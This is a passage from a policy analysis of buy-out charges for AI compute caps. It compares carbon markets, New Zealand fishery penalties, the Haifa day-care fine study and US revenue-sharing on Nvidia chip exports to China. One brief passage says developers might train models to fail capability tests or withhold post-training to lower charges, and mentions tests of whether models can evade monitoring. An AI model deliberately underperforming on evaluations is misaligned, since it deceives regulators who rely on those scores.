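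| 2024 | C$80 | 31% |

Altogether, firms paid C$5 billion to cover 159 million metric tons, or 58 percent of what they owed.

The share fell as the price rose, but the price was probably not the only reason. In December 2022 Alberta published a schedule raising the price from C$50 for 2022 to C$170 for 2030, listed in McCarthy Tétrault's *Alberta government indefinitely freezes cost of TIER fund credits*. The schedule gave firms that held credits good reason to pay C$50 for 2022 and save the credits for a later year, when each would replace a larger payment. That may explain the jump to 86 percent.

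Alberta also limits how much of their obligations firms can cover with credits. S&P Global cites a finding that firms used nearly as many credits as the limit allowed for 2024. Many of the payments that year were therefore compulsory, so the fund price is weak evidence of what it would have cost the firms to cut emissions.

In May 2025 Alberta's government froze the price at C$95 instead of letting it rise to C$110 in 2026. It blamed American tariffs for raising costs and creating uncertainty, according to ICAP's *Alberta cancels scheduled price increase under TIER Regulation*. EY (2026) adds that industries had complained about the cost and warned that production might move elsewhere.

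The freeze mattered less than it might have because credits were plentiful and their price fell throughout 2025. One broker told S&P Global that even if the fund charged $500, it wouldn't matter if TIER credits were easy to buy.

From December 2025, the government also let firms comply by earning credits for investing in approved projects, according to Mondaq's *December 2025 amendments to Alberta's TIER following the MOU*. This threatened to reduce demand for ordinary credits further. In a 2026 agreement with the federal government, Alberta limited the new credits to half of a project's eligible capital costs and up to half of its operating costs, according to Osler's *Future of Canada's carbon markets anchored by Canada-Alberta MOU implementation agreement*. Offering firms a cheaper way to comply can thus weaken a charge even if its price stays the same.

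### Fish that nobody had permission to catch

In fishing, a boat may exceed its limit by accident, and the crew can hide the excess by throwing it overboard. New Zealand divides its fisheries into 638 stocks and gives quota owners a yearly catch entitlement for each stock, which they can sell. A fisher who lands more than their entitlement covers must buy more or pay a "deemed value" for each extra kilogram. According to Fisheries New Zealand's *Review of Sustainability Measures for 2018/19* (2018), the charge should encourage fishers to stay within their entitlements without discouraging them from landing and reporting what they catch.

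These aims pull in opposite directions. Let p be the price of a kilogram of fish at the port, c the cost of catching it and d the deemed value. Let s be the expected penalty for dumping a kilogram of fish, taking into account the chance of getting away with it. A fisher who considers only money will go out to catch extra fish if p − d is greater than c. Once the fish is on board, the cost of catching it is already spent, so the fisher will land it if p − d is greater than −s and dump it otherwise. To prevent both overfishing and dumping, the charge must satisfy

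p − c < d < p + s

Suppose fish sells for NZ$3 a kilogram and costs NZ$1 to catch, and the expected penalty for dumping is NZ$0.50. A charge below NZ$2 makes deliberate overfishing profitable, while one above NZ$3.50 makes it cheaper to dump the fish. Dumping kills the fish anyway and leaves officials with misleading figures for setting the next year's limit. Better inspection raises the expected penalty, so the charge can be higher without making dumping the cheaper option.

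Sometimes no charge achieves both aims. In a case study, the New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries examined ling, which boats mostly catch by accident while fishing for hoki. There were too few ling entitlements to cover this catch, and the ministry thought that even charges well above the port price of NZ$2.56 a kilogram might not deter it. Suppose each ton of hoki comes with 20 kilograms of ling and earns a profit of NZ$500. At a charge of NZ$5 a kilogram, the boat loses about NZ$49 on the ling and keeps fishing. The charge would have to exceed NZ$27 a kilogram to stop it, and few crews would then admit to catching any ling.

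The same could be true of compute. If a developer needed its last few units to finish a training run, it would compare the charge for those units with the value of the whole run.

New Zealand charges fishing crews a higher rate per kilogram the further their catch exceeds what they are entitled to. For stargazer, a bottom-dwelling fish, the Ministry for Primary Industries lists rates from NZ$1 to NZ$2 a kilogram. A crew with a small accidental excess pays little, so it has less reason to hide it. A large excess is more likely to be deliberate, and the crew pays up to twice as much per kilogram. But a crew close to a higher rate gains more by dumping its next fish, so under rising rates the crews with the largest excesses have the most reason to cheat.

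Fishers pay an interim charge during the year and settle the rest at the end. For one stock of rig, a small shark, the interim rate rose from 50 to 90 percent of the annual rate. Fisheries New Zealand made 90 percent its general policy after a 2019 review. The higher interim rate gives fishers less reason to put off buying entitlements. Anyone who owes more than NZ$1,000 loses their fishing permit until they pay, according to Fisheries New Zealand's *Current Deemed value rates*. A similar rule for compute would stop a developer from starting its next run while it still owed for the last one.

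Officials have judged the charges partly by how much fishers pay. The New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries considered NZ$3 million to NZ$4 million a year consistent with small, accidental overruns, and took higher totals as a sign that some fishers were relying on the charge. Low payments are harder to interpret, because fishers could be respecting the limits or dumping fish. The ministry's account of the system's aims includes a test that avoids this problem, which is that fishers should not be paying large charges while others have unused entitlements. If they are, the charge is probably lower than the price at which others would sell.

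### Does a payment change how people see the rule?

A famous experiment suggests that introducing a payment can also weaken people's willingness to follow the rule.

Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to stay late if parents did not collect their children on time. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Six of the centers then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late, while the other four made no change. The number of late parents rose in the centers with a fine, eventually to almost twice the original level. After 12 weeks the centers dropped the fine, but lateness did not return to its old level.

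Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents did not know whether the teacher would become angry or refuse to look after the child if they were often late. Afterward, they could infer that the worst consequence was a small payment. Another explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favor and now saw it as a service they could buy. Either account could explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because parents would remember how small the fine had been.

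The original study was small, with only ten centers. In a comment under the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a reader points out that lateness varied greatly between centers, and that four weeks may be too short to establish what was normal for each. The data were also weekly averages for whole centers, so they cannot show whether many parents were occasionally late or a few were late all the time. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) used the same design with more detailed records.

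Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tested the idea in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* with online survey experiments. Researchers can control the circumstances more in a survey than in a real day-care center, but people's answers may differ from what they would do with a teacher waiting.

The experiment also provides little evidence about large penalties. A fine of 1,000 shekels would surely have brought most parents back on time, even if it had removed their guilt.

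It is less clear how far the result applies to companies. A carmaker's lawyers can read the list of fines, so the company seldom learns anything new about the worst that could happen from being fined. Companies also employ people to compare costs. Still, the fuel economy fines offer some evidence that reputation matters. When Stellantis paid its $235.5 million, it insisted that the payment did not reflect the company's direction, which it had little reason to say if it saw the fine as an ordinary cost.

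The information effect could matter more for compute, where the rules would be new and nobody would know how seriously the government took them. Cedar's managers might infer from a charge of $3 million per permit that exceeding the cap was a minor matter. If the government later decided that exceeding the cap was dangerous and banned it, the managers might be slower to take the ban seriously than if there had never been a charge.

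### When firms paid, and what became of the charges

| Scheme | When firms paid | Did the limit hold? | What happened to the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM | When permits were scarce and controls took years to install | No in 2000, almost in 2001, then yes | Few firms used it once permits became cheap |
| US fuel economy | When efficient fleets cost more than the fine | Some carmakers missed it | Congress cut it to zero |
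| New Zealand carbon | Paying made sense when permits cost more than NZ$25 | The option allowed unlimited excess | A limited reserve replaced it |
| Alberta | When credits were dear, worth saving or restricted | There was no fixed cap | The province froze it |
| New Zealand fisheries | When they lacked entitlements for their catch | Unreported dumping makes this hard to judge | Officials revise the rates for individual stocks |

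Firms often paid because they could not adjust quickly. Power stations needed up to three years to install new equipment, carmakers had already designed their next models, and fishers could not fully control what they caught. A developer, however, can usually estimate a run's compute before starting. More of the excess would therefore be deliberate, and there would be less reason to keep the charge low to protect firms caught by surprise.

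Inflation also weakened some of the charges. The fuel economy fine lost so much of its value that correcting for inflation more than doubled it. Alberta's price also loses value while it stays frozen. The 2026 agreement aims for an effective carbon price of C$130 in 2040, according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the Canada-Alberta MOU*. At 2 percent annual inflation, that would be worth about C$99 in 2026 money, hardly more than the frozen price of C$95.

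Political pressure did more damage, and it grew as the charges began to cost large companies a lot of money. The fuel economy fine lasted for decades while few carmakers paid it. Congress abolished it three years after NHTSA restored the increase in the fine, and two years after news of the record payments. Alberta stopped its planned increases when the price was a little over halfway to its target. A compute charge might face the same pressure sooner, because a few developers would pay nearly all of it.

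The Canadian agreement is designed to make such reversals expensive. It uses contracts for difference, in which a government promises an investor a certain carbon price and pays the difference if the actual price is lower. If either government breaks its pricing commitments or repeals its carbon pricing law, that government becomes liable for the whole cost of the contracts. A compute regulator could offer similar contracts to developers that invested in more efficient training because they expected a high charge. A later government could still cut the charge, but it would have to compensate those developers.

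## Have governments already sold exceptions to compute controls?

The United States has come close to selling exceptions to compute controls, and closer than any other government. Since 2022 it has barred Nvidia from selling its leading AI chips to China, but in August 2025 it began allowing some restricted sales in return for a share of the revenue. This only loosely resembles a buy-out charge on training, because the chip seller pays rather than a developer that trains models on the chips.

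### From 15 percent to 25 percent

Companies need a license from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export advanced chips. After the first restrictions, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell in China. The government stopped those sales in April 2025, then allowed them again on the condition that Nvidia give it 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia's rival AMD would do the same for its MI308 chip. According to AIwire's *Trump Ties AI Chip Exports to Revenue Sharing*, President Trump first asked for 20 percent and settled for 15 after talking to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

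In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25 percent. A year later, Huang told members of Congress that Trump had opened at 50 percent, that he himself had suggested 15, and that Trump had decided on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Nothing in Huang's account suggests that either man started from an estimate of the harm the chips might do.

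Two documents put the new terms into effect in January 2026. The first was a licensing rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had presumed it would refuse applications to export these chips to China and Macau, but under the rule it reviews them case by case. The rule covers chips up to roughly the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, with limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. For each chip, the total computing power a company ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The company must also show that American orders will not suffer, that no military user will have access to the chips, and that an independent American laboratory will test each shipment in the United States. The rule does not mention a payment.

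A day later, the presidential proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) imposed the payment, a 25 percent duty on imports of a narrow class of AI chips. It exempted chips that stay in the United States for uses such as data centers and research. The body of the proclamation does not mention China.

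The two documents nevertheless work together. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, but BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments to China from abroad, and the testing must take place in the United States. A chip bound for China must therefore enter the United States first, and the importer owes the duty because the chip will not stay there. Importers who re-export goods can often reclaim the duty, but the proclamation rules that out. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the duty essentially carries out Trump's promise of a 25 percent share.

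### What the government sold

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. Around ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

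In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped despite being approved, the South China Morning Post reports. China was restricting imports as well, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales* (2026).

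| Terms | Chips | Government's share | Nvidia's reported sales | Largest possible payment on those sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | H20, MI308 | 15% | About $50 million by late October 2025 | $7.5 million |
| January 2026 | H200, MI325X | 25% | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 | $600 million |

The first sales figure comes from Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's accounts. The second covers every licensed chip in the Hopper family, which includes the H200 and the H20. The government probably collected less than $600 million on those sales, because the H20 is too slow for the new duty to apply, and the customs value may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

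On November 17, 2026, Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A day earlier, BIS had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely in data centers abroad, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

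### How it differs from a buy-out charge

| | Buy-out charge on compute | American chip terms |
|---|---|---|
| Does paying guarantee permission? | Yes | No, BIS decides each application |
| Can a company exceed the volume limit by paying more? | Yes | No |
| Who pays? | The developer using excess compute | The company importing the chips |
| What does the payment depend on? | The number of missing permits | The value of the chips |
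| How does the government set it? | In advance, by a published rule | By negotiation, then by proclamation |

A company that pays a buy-out charge does not need a permit, but Nvidia needed a permit and also had to pay. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could send at most 500,000 to China, and it could not pay to send more. The duty therefore resembles a tax on permits more than a buy-out charge.

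The duty wasn't based on an estimate of harm, but this contrast is weaker because carbon markets have seldom based their charges on one either. Still, California's legislature told its regulator to consider the harm from emissions. The proclamation justifies the duty by America's dependence on imported chips, which has little to do with what a Chinese company might do with an H200.

The duty was also too low to discourage Nvidia from selling. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions* puts the price of an H200 at around $27,000, so the duty is about $6,750. Nvidia's gross margin, its share of revenue left after production costs, was 72.4 percent in mid-2025, according to Fortune (2025). If the H200 earned the same margin, Nvidia would keep about $12,800 per chip after the duty, and about $6,000 even under Trump's opening demand of 50 percent. Huang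 told Congress that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25 percent on its newer Blackwell chips. Licenses and Chinese import restrictions held sales down, and the duty had very little effect on them.

The duty also amounts to a charge per unit of compute. An H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second. Running at 40 percent of that speed for four years, about 200 of these chips would supply 10^25 FLOP, the size of one permit in the earlier example, and the duty on them is about $1.35 million. A charge on hardware is the same whether the buyer trains a dangerous model or runs a translation service, so it cannot discourage only the dangerous use.

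### Revenue and national security

Trump said the 25 percent would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. Kessler defended the sales themselves, saying that allowing them under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia likewise told investors that every licensed sale would help the US economy. Huang argues that export controls spurred China to develop its own chips, and that the US needs programmers around the world to keep building on American technology. If he is right, the sales do good, and the case for charging for them is weak except as a way to raise money.

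Critics think the sales do serious harm. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the sales ease the pressure on China and give it time to switch to its own chips. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of the 15 percent deal that the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue.

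If Krishnamoorthi's objection means that no payment can ever justify a risk, it would also rule out a well-designed charge. Governments do accept payment for some harms, including pollution that kills people. But such a charge works by making the buyer weigh the harm, and nobody can check whether the 25 percent charge does that without an estimate of the harm. The money also goes to the US Treasury, while the damage from a stronger Chinese military could fall on Taiwan or Japan.

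Several members of Congress want more oversight instead of a higher payment. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. It would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licensed advanced chips for China, similar to the notice Congress already gets of arms sales. A year later, he and the chairman of the House committee on China urged Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

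### Can the government lawfully sell a license?

The US Constitution forbids taxes and duties on exports. AIwire explains that this is a serious obstacle if the 15 percent charge was a tax, but that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 might allow it if it was a regulatory fee that paid for oversight.

Nvidia's payment raises two legal problems. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exported goods because it rose with the value of the cargo rather than with the services each exporter used. A fixed share of revenue has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application. The administration could reply that Nvidia was paying for the sale, not the application, but that would make the payment look even more like a tax.

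Collecting the money as an import duty avoids the wording of these prohibitions, because a 1962 trade law lets the president tax imports that threaten national security and the constitutional ban covers only exports. A challenger could argue that the duty is an export tax that the government collects early, since it applies only to chips that later leave the country. Nvidia would be the obvious challenger, but it needs licenses from the government it would be suing.

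A buy-out charge on training inside the United States would not be an export tax, but Congress would still have to authorize it. If Congress did so openly, the government would not need to disguise the charge as another kind of payment.

### When the government profits from exceptions

A government that earns money from exceptions has a reason to grant them. In the earlier comparison of charges and limits, another unit of compute was worth 14 − q billion dollars when demand was high, where q was the number of excess units already in use. If the government charges t billion dollars per unit, developers use 14 − t excess units and pay t(14 − t) billion dollars in total. Revenue is highest when the charge is $7 billion per unit, at which the government sells seven units and collects $49 billion.

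| Harm from each unit, in billions of dollars | Charge equal to the harm | Units sold | Revenue | Revenue given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 24 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

A charge of 7 raises the most money in every row, whatever the harm. By setting the right charge instead, the government gives up almost none of that revenue when the harm is moderate but all of it when the compute is very dangerous, so it is most tempted to undercharge when undercharging does the most damage.

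Case-by-case licensing gives companies another reason to please officials. KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave $25 million toward the White House ballroom a month before Trump allowed the H200 sales. Huang said the two were unrelated. If any developer could pay a published charge, a company would gain less from officials' goodwill, though it could still lobby for a lower rate. Trump has also said he has considered having the government take a stake in Nvidia. As a shareholder, the government would profit from the company's sales even if it charged nothing for licenses.

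How the government spends the money affects how badly it wants more. The regulator gains nothing directly from money that goes into general revenue, as customs duties do. But the finance ministry and elected politicians still gain, and they may be the people who appoint the regulator.

Earmarking the money for safety research could reduce the harm from excess compute. But the fund would be empty in years when every developer stayed within its permits, which would hurt researchers who depended on it. A legislature could also cut its ordinary safety budget as the fund grew. It would be safer to pay inspectors and permanent staff from taxes and use the charge only for one-off grants awarded by a separate body. The research would still come too late to make the training run that incurred the charge any safer.

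The regulator could instead buy permits and cancel them. Suppose Cedar pays $30 million for ten excess units, and permits cost $1 million the following year. The regulator can cancel ten for $10 million and bring the two-year total back to 200, as a make-good obligation would. This works only while permits cost less than the charge. If developers are still paying the $3 million charge, Alder can sell the regulator ten permits for $30 million, use that money to pay the charges on its own excess, and train exactly as before, so nobody uses less compute.

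Plan A's dividend from its permit auctions would start at $45,000 a person in 2032, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. For roughly 270 million American adults, that would total about $12 trillion, or three-quarters of the $16 trillion that the robot permits would be worth.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) offers some support for sharing out this kind of income. In its model, once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. Taxing that capital and dividing the proceeds equally would reduce inequality for as long as the payments kept pace with the owners' income. Such a dividend needs revenue that is large and grows with the economy. A buy-out charge that deters excess compute raises very little, so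 it would be a poor way to fund one. If it did raise a lot, every voter would profit each time a developer exceeded its permits.

Auctioning a fixed number of permits avoids that problem, and under Plan A the United States could not issue more without breaking its agreement with China. But people could come to depend on the auctions for income. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario. A tighter limit would not necessarily reduce the dividend, because each permit would sell for more. But if a safety scare forced the government to stop issuing permits, most households would lose the income they had come to rely on.

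## Where does the comparison between compute and carbon break down?

Most of the evidence on buy-out charges comes from pollution markets, and in some ways compute would be easier to regulate than pollution. Cloud providers already meter compute, and developers track their own use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute, and announces that outside evaluators will get access to its internal data. Compute is also so expensive that a large hidden run would show up in financial records. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). And a regulator would have to watch only a handful of leading developers, while the RECLAIM pollution market covered almost 400 sites.

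Christoph recommends copying carbon markets but also warns that "compute is not harm". Four differences between compute and carbon affect how a charge would work.

### A later cut does not undo a training run

Because carbon dioxide builds up over many years, a power station that emits one ton over its limit this year and one ton under it next year has almost the same effect on the climate as one that meets its limit in both years. A make-good obligation therefore repairs most of the damage.

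The danger from AI depends more on what the most capable models can do than on the total amount of training. If Cedar surrenders its ten missing permits a year late, total compute returns to the cap, but the 50-unit model still exists. By then Cedar may have used it to build a successor, or thieves may have copied it.

For compute, a make-good obligation is mostly an extra payment. It would repair more if Cedar had to keep the model switched off until it surrendered the missing permits, because researchers would have a year to study the model. This wouldn't help if the danger arose during training.

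Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show why time to learn is valuable when mistakes may be permanent. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new one will lead to a disaster. If it does, each sector using it may be unable to give it up. The damage is proportional to how good the technology has become.

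Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In one numerical example, the chance starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 percent.

The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do least harm. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the disaster would be worse, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only if the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. Otherwise, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

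Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this is

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would arrive, and η is the chance that a sector could not switch back. Q is the quality of the technology, which in the example equals a sector's yearly output. The yearly damage is δQ, of which the firm bears γQ. The discount rate is ρ, and the technology's growth rate is g.

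With the example's values (μ = 0.2, λ = 0.05, η = 0.5, ρ = 0.04 and g = 0.026) and an assumed δ − γ of 2, the tax is about 71 percent of the sector's output. Halving the chance of being unable to switch back would halve the tax, and the tax would be zero if every sector could always switch back. If growth were 3.8 percent instead of 2.6 percent, the tax would be five times the sector's output, which amounts to a ban.

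The right tax also changes over time, rising as the technology improves and falling as people become more confident that no disaster is coming. With growth of 2.6 percent, it initially falls by about 1.4 percent a year. It eventually disappears only if people learn about the danger faster (λ) than the technology improves (g). California's price ceiling, by contrast, follows a fixed schedule regardless of what scientists discover. A compute regulator would need a charge that could move in either direction as evidence came in.

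Another weakness of a single tax rate for all sectors is that it can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which firms adopt, and the firms with the least to lose themselves will adopt first. For example, AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, and find that combining this with a tax works better than either policy alone. A uniform charge per FLOP would have the same weakness as a single tax rate.

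The model describes the use of a technology rather than its invention, so it applies more directly to running AI models than to training them. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. If they learned mainly from using it, the case for waiting would be weaker.

### A unit of compute buys more every year

A ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same harm whether a factory emits it this year or next, but the same number of FLOPs produces a more capable model each year as training methods improve.

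Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C, and assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute in FLOP and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

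Suppose that next year Cedar could get the same capability from 1.7 excess units as it gets from ten today. At $3 million a unit, the total charge for that extra capability would fall from $30 million to $5 million. To keep the total at $30 million, the regulator would have to raise the charge per unit to $18 million, and then multiply it by six again every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Charge per unit now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
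|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $3 million | $6 million | $12 million | $24 million |
| Threefold | $3 million | $9 million | $27 million | $81 million |
| Sixfold | $3 million | $18 million | $108 million | $648 million |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only three families of models, and the results ranged from no gain to fiftyfold a year. MIRI's draft agreement relies on an estimate of threefold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. Together, these gains amount to a little under twofold a year, but their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and they did not study post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even estimates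 that agree often measure different things. If the regulator assumed sixfold and the true figure was twofold, its charge would be 27 times too high after three years.

Raising the charge would not be enough anyway, because developers pay it only for compute beyond their permits. If each permit still covered 10^25 FLOP, the hundred permits would support six times as much capability-adjusted compute after a year, and developers would pay no charge on it. The regulator could solve both problems by keeping the charge at $3 million per permit and reducing the compute that each permit covers, to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year. Developers would then have to cut their training compute by five-sixths every year to stay within the same number of permits. That would be hard to defend when, by Epoch AI's estimate, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

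Shrinking the permits would also stop a make-good obligation from becoming harsher than intended. If permits stayed the same size, the ten permits Cedar surrendered a year late could have supported as much capability as 60 of this year's.

Recent disclosures suggest that the problem is already serious. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world. In the example, each would have needed fewer than ten permits, so a cap that looks tight for Cedar might hardly have affected Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic now recommends regulating large developers'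 models from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26.

Cheaper training also makes it easier to avoid a charge by hiding a run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, points out that Plan A would publish algorithmic discoveries on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, so much depends on how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous.

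Developers can also make a model look cheaper than it is. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported spending less than $6 million on its V3 model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) explains that this figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. The paper recommends counting everything that goes into a model, including discarded experiments, and updating the rules every three to six months. If Cedar had to pay for excess compute and the regulator counted only the final run, Cedar could use most of its compute on a "teacher" model and keep the final run within its permits.

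A charge that counts experiments could also slow efficiency gains, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, halving research compute would slow progress by about 27 percent. A charge on all research compute would therefore go out of date more slowly than one on final training runs.

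### Charging for capability or risk

The regulator could avoid these conversions by charging for capability directly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a possible measure: perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text after pre-training. Lower is better. Pachocki wants perplexity to inform shared safety standards. He does not propose charging for it, but a regulator could in principle set a limit and charge developers whose models score below it. Better training methods would not make the limit out of date, because they would lower the measured perplexity.

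Kaplan objects that the measure misses post-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same pre-training loss (another way of expressing perplexity). Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. A charge based on loss would have cost OpenAI more for GPT-4.5 than for the more capable o3.

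A charge on FLOP can be wrong in similar ways. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. But a charge on loss also steers developers toward heavier post-training, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. Companies also measure loss on their own data, so their figures aren't comparable.

Scores on tests taken after training would capture more of what a model can do. But developers normally want high scores, and a charge based on scores would give them a reason to want low ones. A company could hold back some post-training until after the test, or train the model to fail it. As with Christoph's risk multiplier, the developer would also get the bill too late to shrink the run.

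Kaplan would combine a capability score with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and auditors inside the companies. None of these converts easily into dollars. They would be more useful for adjusting the charge on a developer's next run, with a multiplier like Christoph's, than for replacing FLOP as the unit.

### A market with very few traders

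Carbon markets have hundreds or thousands of participants, so most firms cannot move the price by themselves. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analyzed what happens when one firm can. A dominant firm with more permits than it needs holds some back to keep the price high, and one with too few buys less than it otherwise would to keep the price low. The firm has no reason to distort the price only if it starts with exactly the number of permits it would use in a competitive market.

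Alder is in this position because it is the only developer with permits to spare. A fixed buy-out charge limits the price it can demand for them. The charge also stops Alder from shutting out its competitor Cedar by refusing to sell, because Cedar can always pay the regulator instead. This argument for buy-out charges matters much more for compute than for carbon.

The protection disappears if the charge is a multiple of the market price, because a sham trade can raise the charge as easily as lower it. If the multiple is five, Alder could sell Birch one permit for $4 million and return the money through another deal. Cedar would then owe $20 million for each missing permit, or $200 million for ten, at almost no cost to its rivals.

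A limited reserve is vulnerable too. If the regulator auctions only ten extra permits, Alder could outbid Cedar by offering slightly more than $5 million for each. It would spend just over $50 million on permits it did not need, which would be worthwhile if Cedar's larger model would have reduced Alder's profits by more than that. The regulator could prevent this by selling only to developers that can show they are short of permits, and by limiting how many unused permits each may hold.

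A permit system that covered all AI computing would have more traders. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. But even a broad market might not stay competitive for long. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a roughly 30 percent increase in AI chip rental prices in 2026. If their computing power kept growing a third faster than the world's, their combined share would rise from around 20 percent to around 80 percent within five years.

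Competitors sometimes sell each other what they need. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for computing power, including all of one large data center. A company short of permits might likewise be able to buy them from a rival, though largely on the seller's terms.

### When a run's value depends on rivals

If one power station burns more coal, electricity becomes cheaper and other stations have less reason to burn more themselves. AI developers may instead have more reason to use compute when a rival uses more, because part of the value of a larger model comes from being ahead or not falling behind. The leading developers are close together. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the best score rises by 0.55 a year, a gap of four or five months.

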